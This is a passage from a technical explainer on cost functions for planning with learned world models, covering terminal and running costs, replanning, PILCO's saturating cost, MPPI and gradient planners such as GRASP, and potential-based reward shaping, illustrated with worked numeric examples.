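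Predictions may be good enough for longer plans on some tasks. On TwoRoom, Singh ran the model 75 steps ahead, compared with the planner's 25, and measured an error of 0.189, on a scale where assuming that nothing moves gives 1. But a longer plan also gives CEM more numbers to search over, so it may not find the route even if the predictions are accurate.

### Which predicted state should count?

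Running costs have an advantage when the agent replans before it finishes its plan. LeWM's default planner doesn't do this, but many controllers predict H steps and carry out only the first K. A terminal cost then scores the state at step H, although the controller never carries out the planned steps after K.

*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) examined this mismatch in models like LeWM and found that scoring at step H can make a usable model look bad.

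For example, suppose the goal is two moves away, and the agent plans five steps but carries out only the first before replanning. Each step is either a move towards the goal or a wait. Ten plans have two moves and three waits. They all end at the goal, so they all have a terminal cost of 0, but only four begin with a move. If the planner picks one of the ten at random each cycle, the agent has a 60% chance of waiting in each cycle until it makes its first move. After that, the best plans have one move and four waits, and only one of these five plans begins with the move. The agent therefore takes 7.5 cycles on average to make two moves, even with perfect predictions and a perfect distance.

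Vesessook and Yang tried two repairs. *Prefix-terminal scoring* measures the distance at the end of the part of the plan that the agent will carry out. In the example, this gives a plan that begins with a move a lower cost than one that begins with a wait. A running cost has the same effect because it adds up the distances after each step, so delay raises the total. Moving at once gives distances of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, a total of 1, while waiting three times first gives 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, a total of 7.

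Prefix-terminal scoring fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom, and running costs substantially reduced failures on a broader set of standard tasks. So some failures that look like faults in the model or its distance come from the step at which the planner applies the distance. Vesessook and Yang recommend that studies report how often the agent replans and which predicted state the cost function evaluates. Without those two settings, a difference in success between two models is hard to interpret.

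Both repairs make the planner more short-sighted. Under prefix-terminal scoring, actions after step K don't affect the score, so the planner effectively has a horizon of K. On the lake, an agent at 3.5 that scores only its first two steps can cover 1.4, less than the 1.93 it needs, so it retreats. A running cost counts later steps, but it also penalises every step of a detour.

This limitation was severe on TwoRoom Far Door, a test in which the direct route is deceptive. Among planners that relied on a single latent score, including some that used *value bootstrapping* (adding an estimate of what will happen after the plan ends), the best reached 26.5% of goals. A relative of the subgoal methods, which chose waypoints and used a local controller to reach them, succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7% of attempts. Nearest retrieval, a simple lookup used as a control, also did well, so the improvement may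 not require an elaborate way of choosing waypoints.

### Averaging over uncertain outcomes

LeWM predicts a single latent for each plan. If a model instead predicts several possible outcomes with their probabilities, the planner can average the cost over them. The shape of the cost then determines whether uncertainty counts for or against a plan.

Suppose one plan certainly ends at distance 4, and another has an equal chance of ending at 1 or 7.

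| Cost | Certain 4 | 1 or 7 | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Squared distance | 16 | 25 | The certain one |
| Saturating cost | 1.00 | 0.70 | The uncertain one |

Under the saturating cost, distances of 4 and 7 both cost about 1, while a distance of 1 costs much less. The uncertain plan therefore has a lower expected cost than the certain one. Close to the goal this reverses. A certain distance of 0.5 costs 0.12, while an equal chance of 0 or 1 has an expected cost of 0.20.

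An older method, PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control), uses such a cost. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, wanted robots to learn a task from very few trials. With so little data, many different models fit what the robot has seen, and a planner that relies on just one of them can be confidently wrong. PILCO therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible outcomes and is less certain far from its data. It works in a loop:

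1. The robot makes random movements and records what happens.
2. The method fits the Gaussian process to all the recordings so far.
3. It predicts a distribution over states for each step of a trial and adjusts the controller to lower the total expected cost, E[c(x₀)] + … + E[c(x_T)].
4. The robot tries the new controller, adds the recording to the data and returns to step 2.

The cost of a state x is

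c(x) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x_target‖²/σ_c²)

where σ_c sets the width of the region around the target in which the cost is low. With σ_c² = 2, this is the saturating cost in the tables.

Suppose the state is a single number and the prediction is Gaussian, with its mean at a distance m from the target and a standard deviation of s. For σ_c² = 2, the expected cost is

1 − exp(−m² / (2(1 + s²))) / √(1 + s²)

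Raising s from 0 to 2 lowers the expected cost from 1.00 to 0.91 at m = 4, but raises it from 0 to 0.55 at m = 0. A little uncertainty lowers the expected cost when m is above 1 and raises it when m is below 1, because the cost curve bends downwards beyond a distance of 1 and upwards within it.

While its predictions end far from the target, PILCO therefore favours controllers whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. This makes the robot explore without a separate exploration bonus. Once the predictions end near the target, PILCO favours controllers that reliably keep the robot there.

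PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. The pendulum may have to swing back and forth to reach the top, so some movements take it away from the target. The saturating cost suits this task because all positions far from the target have about the same cost, so swinging back adds little. But the experiment tested the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the saturating cost contributed.

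The preference for uncertain outcomes is useful because the robot then tries them, and the new recordings correct the model. A planner that learns from fixed recordings gets no such correction, so the same preference would steer it towards plans whose predicted outcomes are least certain. Spieler and Behnke's uncertainty penalty steers the planner away from those plans.

### Slopes and sampling weights

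Some planners use the size of the cost as well as how it ranks candidates. A gradient planner follows the cost's slope. Another common method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), samples candidates as CEM does but averages them with weights proportional to exp(−cost/λ), where λ sets how strongly low-cost candidates dominate. The last column of the table gives the weights for two candidates that end at distances 3 and 4, with λ = 1.

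| Cost | Slope at distance 1 | Slope at distance 4 | MPPI weights for distances 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 1 | 73% and 27% |
| Squared distance | 2 | 8 | 99.9% and 0.1% |
| Saturating cost | 0.61 | 0.001 | 50.3% and 49.7% |

All three costs rank the candidates in the same order, so CEM would behave the same with each cost. MPPI nearly copies the better candidate with squared distance, but averages the two almost equally with the saturating cost. A gradient planner at distance 4 also barely moves with the saturating cost. PILCO follows gradients too, so it can get stuck if σ_c is small and none of its predictions overlap the region around the target.

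*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) lists flat regions and poor local minima among the main obstacles to gradient-based planning. A wider saturating cost or a squared distance can provide a slope where there was none, but it can't make that slope point in the right direction. If the learned distance has a spurious basin, every increasing function of it has a local minimum in the same place.

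Gradient planners have a further problem with terminal costs. To compute how the first action affects the last state, the planner has to trace a small change through every prediction in between. Ten predictions that each halve the change shrink it about a thousandfold, and ten that each double it magnify it by as much. The slope of the cost with respect to early actions can therefore be tiny or enormous, even when the distance is smooth.

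Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, address this with a planner called GRASP. It treats the states along the path as quantities to adjust, together with the actions, so it never has to trace the slope through a long chain in its main updates. With F for the world model, s_t for the state at step t, a_t for the action and g for the goal, it minimises

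Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² + w Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − g‖²

The first sum penalises gaps between the model's predicted state and the next state on the path. The second, which Psenka and colleagues call a dense goal loss, measures the distance to the goal after every step, so each action gets its own gradient towards the goal. The weight w balances the two.

Psenka and colleagues needed the dense loss because of another fix. When they let gradients change the states freely, the optimiser could lower the cost by slightly changing a state far from the goal so that the model wrongly predicted reaching the goal in one step. To prevent this, they blocked the gradient through the model's state input. Without that gradient, the path drifted back to whatever the current actions produced, regardless of the goal. The dense loss gave the optimiser a direction towards the goal again.

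A dense loss is a form of running cost, so it should discourage detours. Psenka and colleagues plot a successful PushT path whose distance to the goal first rises, so the task requires detours. GRASP counters this bias against detours by adding random noise to the states, which can move the path off a bad route, and by returning to the plain terminal cost for 25 gradient steps every 100 updates.

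The success rates below come from 500 PushT trials per setting, with no replanning.

| Horizon | CEM | Ordinary gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

GRASP does better than the others on the longer plans, though it still fails on most of them. At a horizon of 40, success fell to 54.8% without the noise, to 46.6% with ordinary state gradients and to 1.6% without the return to the terminal cost. None of these variants removes only the dense loss, so its contribution is unknown.

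Psenka and colleagues also count success inside the learned model, so a plan that the model wrongly predicts will reach the goal counts as a success. The results therefore show that GRASP is better at finding plans that the model predicts will succeed. For Goodhart's law, it matters more how many of those plans work in the simulator, particularly since the optimiser had already found false one-step solutions when the state gradients were left in place.

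### Rewarding progress

In reinforcement learning, designers often give an agent extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. A badly chosen extra reward can change what the agent learns to do, but a well-known result shows how to add a distance to the objective without changing which behaviour is best.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because each lap earned rewards on the way towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

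Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version. Four places lie in a row. Each move between them has a reward of −1, and moving from the last place to the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 to the reward for each move between places in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so every round trip adds 1 to the total. With no time limit, the agent can always increase its total by making another round trip before it goes to the goal, so it never reaches the goal.

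The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a potential Φ(s) and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. In Klassen's example, a step back now costs 1 + 3 = 4, so a round trip costs 2, as it did before shaping.

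The reason is that the added terms cancel along a path. Over H steps they sum to

Σ γᵗ (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A path with distances 3, 4, 4, 0 collects −1, 0 and 4, a total of 3. A path with distances 3, 2, 1, 0 collects 1 three times, also a total of 3. Shaping gives the agent feedback along the way but doesn't favour either route.

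The same cancellation applies to each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward available after action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, shaping doesn't change which action is best. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state, and that this state has a potential of 0.

Using this theorem to score each plan on how much closer every step brings the agent would not make LeWM's distance any safer if γ is 1 and Φ(s) = −d(s), because the plans would be ranked exactly as they are by the terminal cost LeWM already uses. The sum over a plan is d(s₀) − d(s_H), and d(s₀) is the same for every candidate because they all start from the same state, so the ranking depends only on the last distance, d(s_H).

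The theorem doesn't protect this planner because it only guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies under an original reward, and LeWM's objective contains only the distance. If we treat the distance as shaping, the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal under it, so the theorem doesn't rule out any policy.

Adding a real reward, such as −1 for every step before the goal, doesn't help if the plans are too short. The theorem concerns the total over a whole task, where the final potential is the same whatever route the agent takes, or discounting makes it vanish. A short-horizon planner compares plans that stop in different places. If none of them reaches the goal, each gets the same −1 per step, so they differ only in the distance from where they stop. On the lake, an agent at 3.5 with such short plans would still retreat and settle at the far end of the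 road, though it wouldn't ride in circles, since a round trip earns nothing.

The theorem doesn't cover a running cost either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes between rewarding the value of a potential at each step and rewarding its improvement. Adding up distances is like rewarding the value, so the middle terms don't cancel, and every step spent far from the goal adds to a route's total. That is why squaring the distances could give plan B a lower cost than plan A.

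A short-horizon planner would choose correctly if the potential were minus the true number of steps left to the goal. It would then add the steps already taken to the steps still needed and pick the plan with the smallest total. Klassen likewise notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, and suggests approximating it. When plans stop short of the goal, that approximation has to rank their final states correctly, which the learned distance failed to do.
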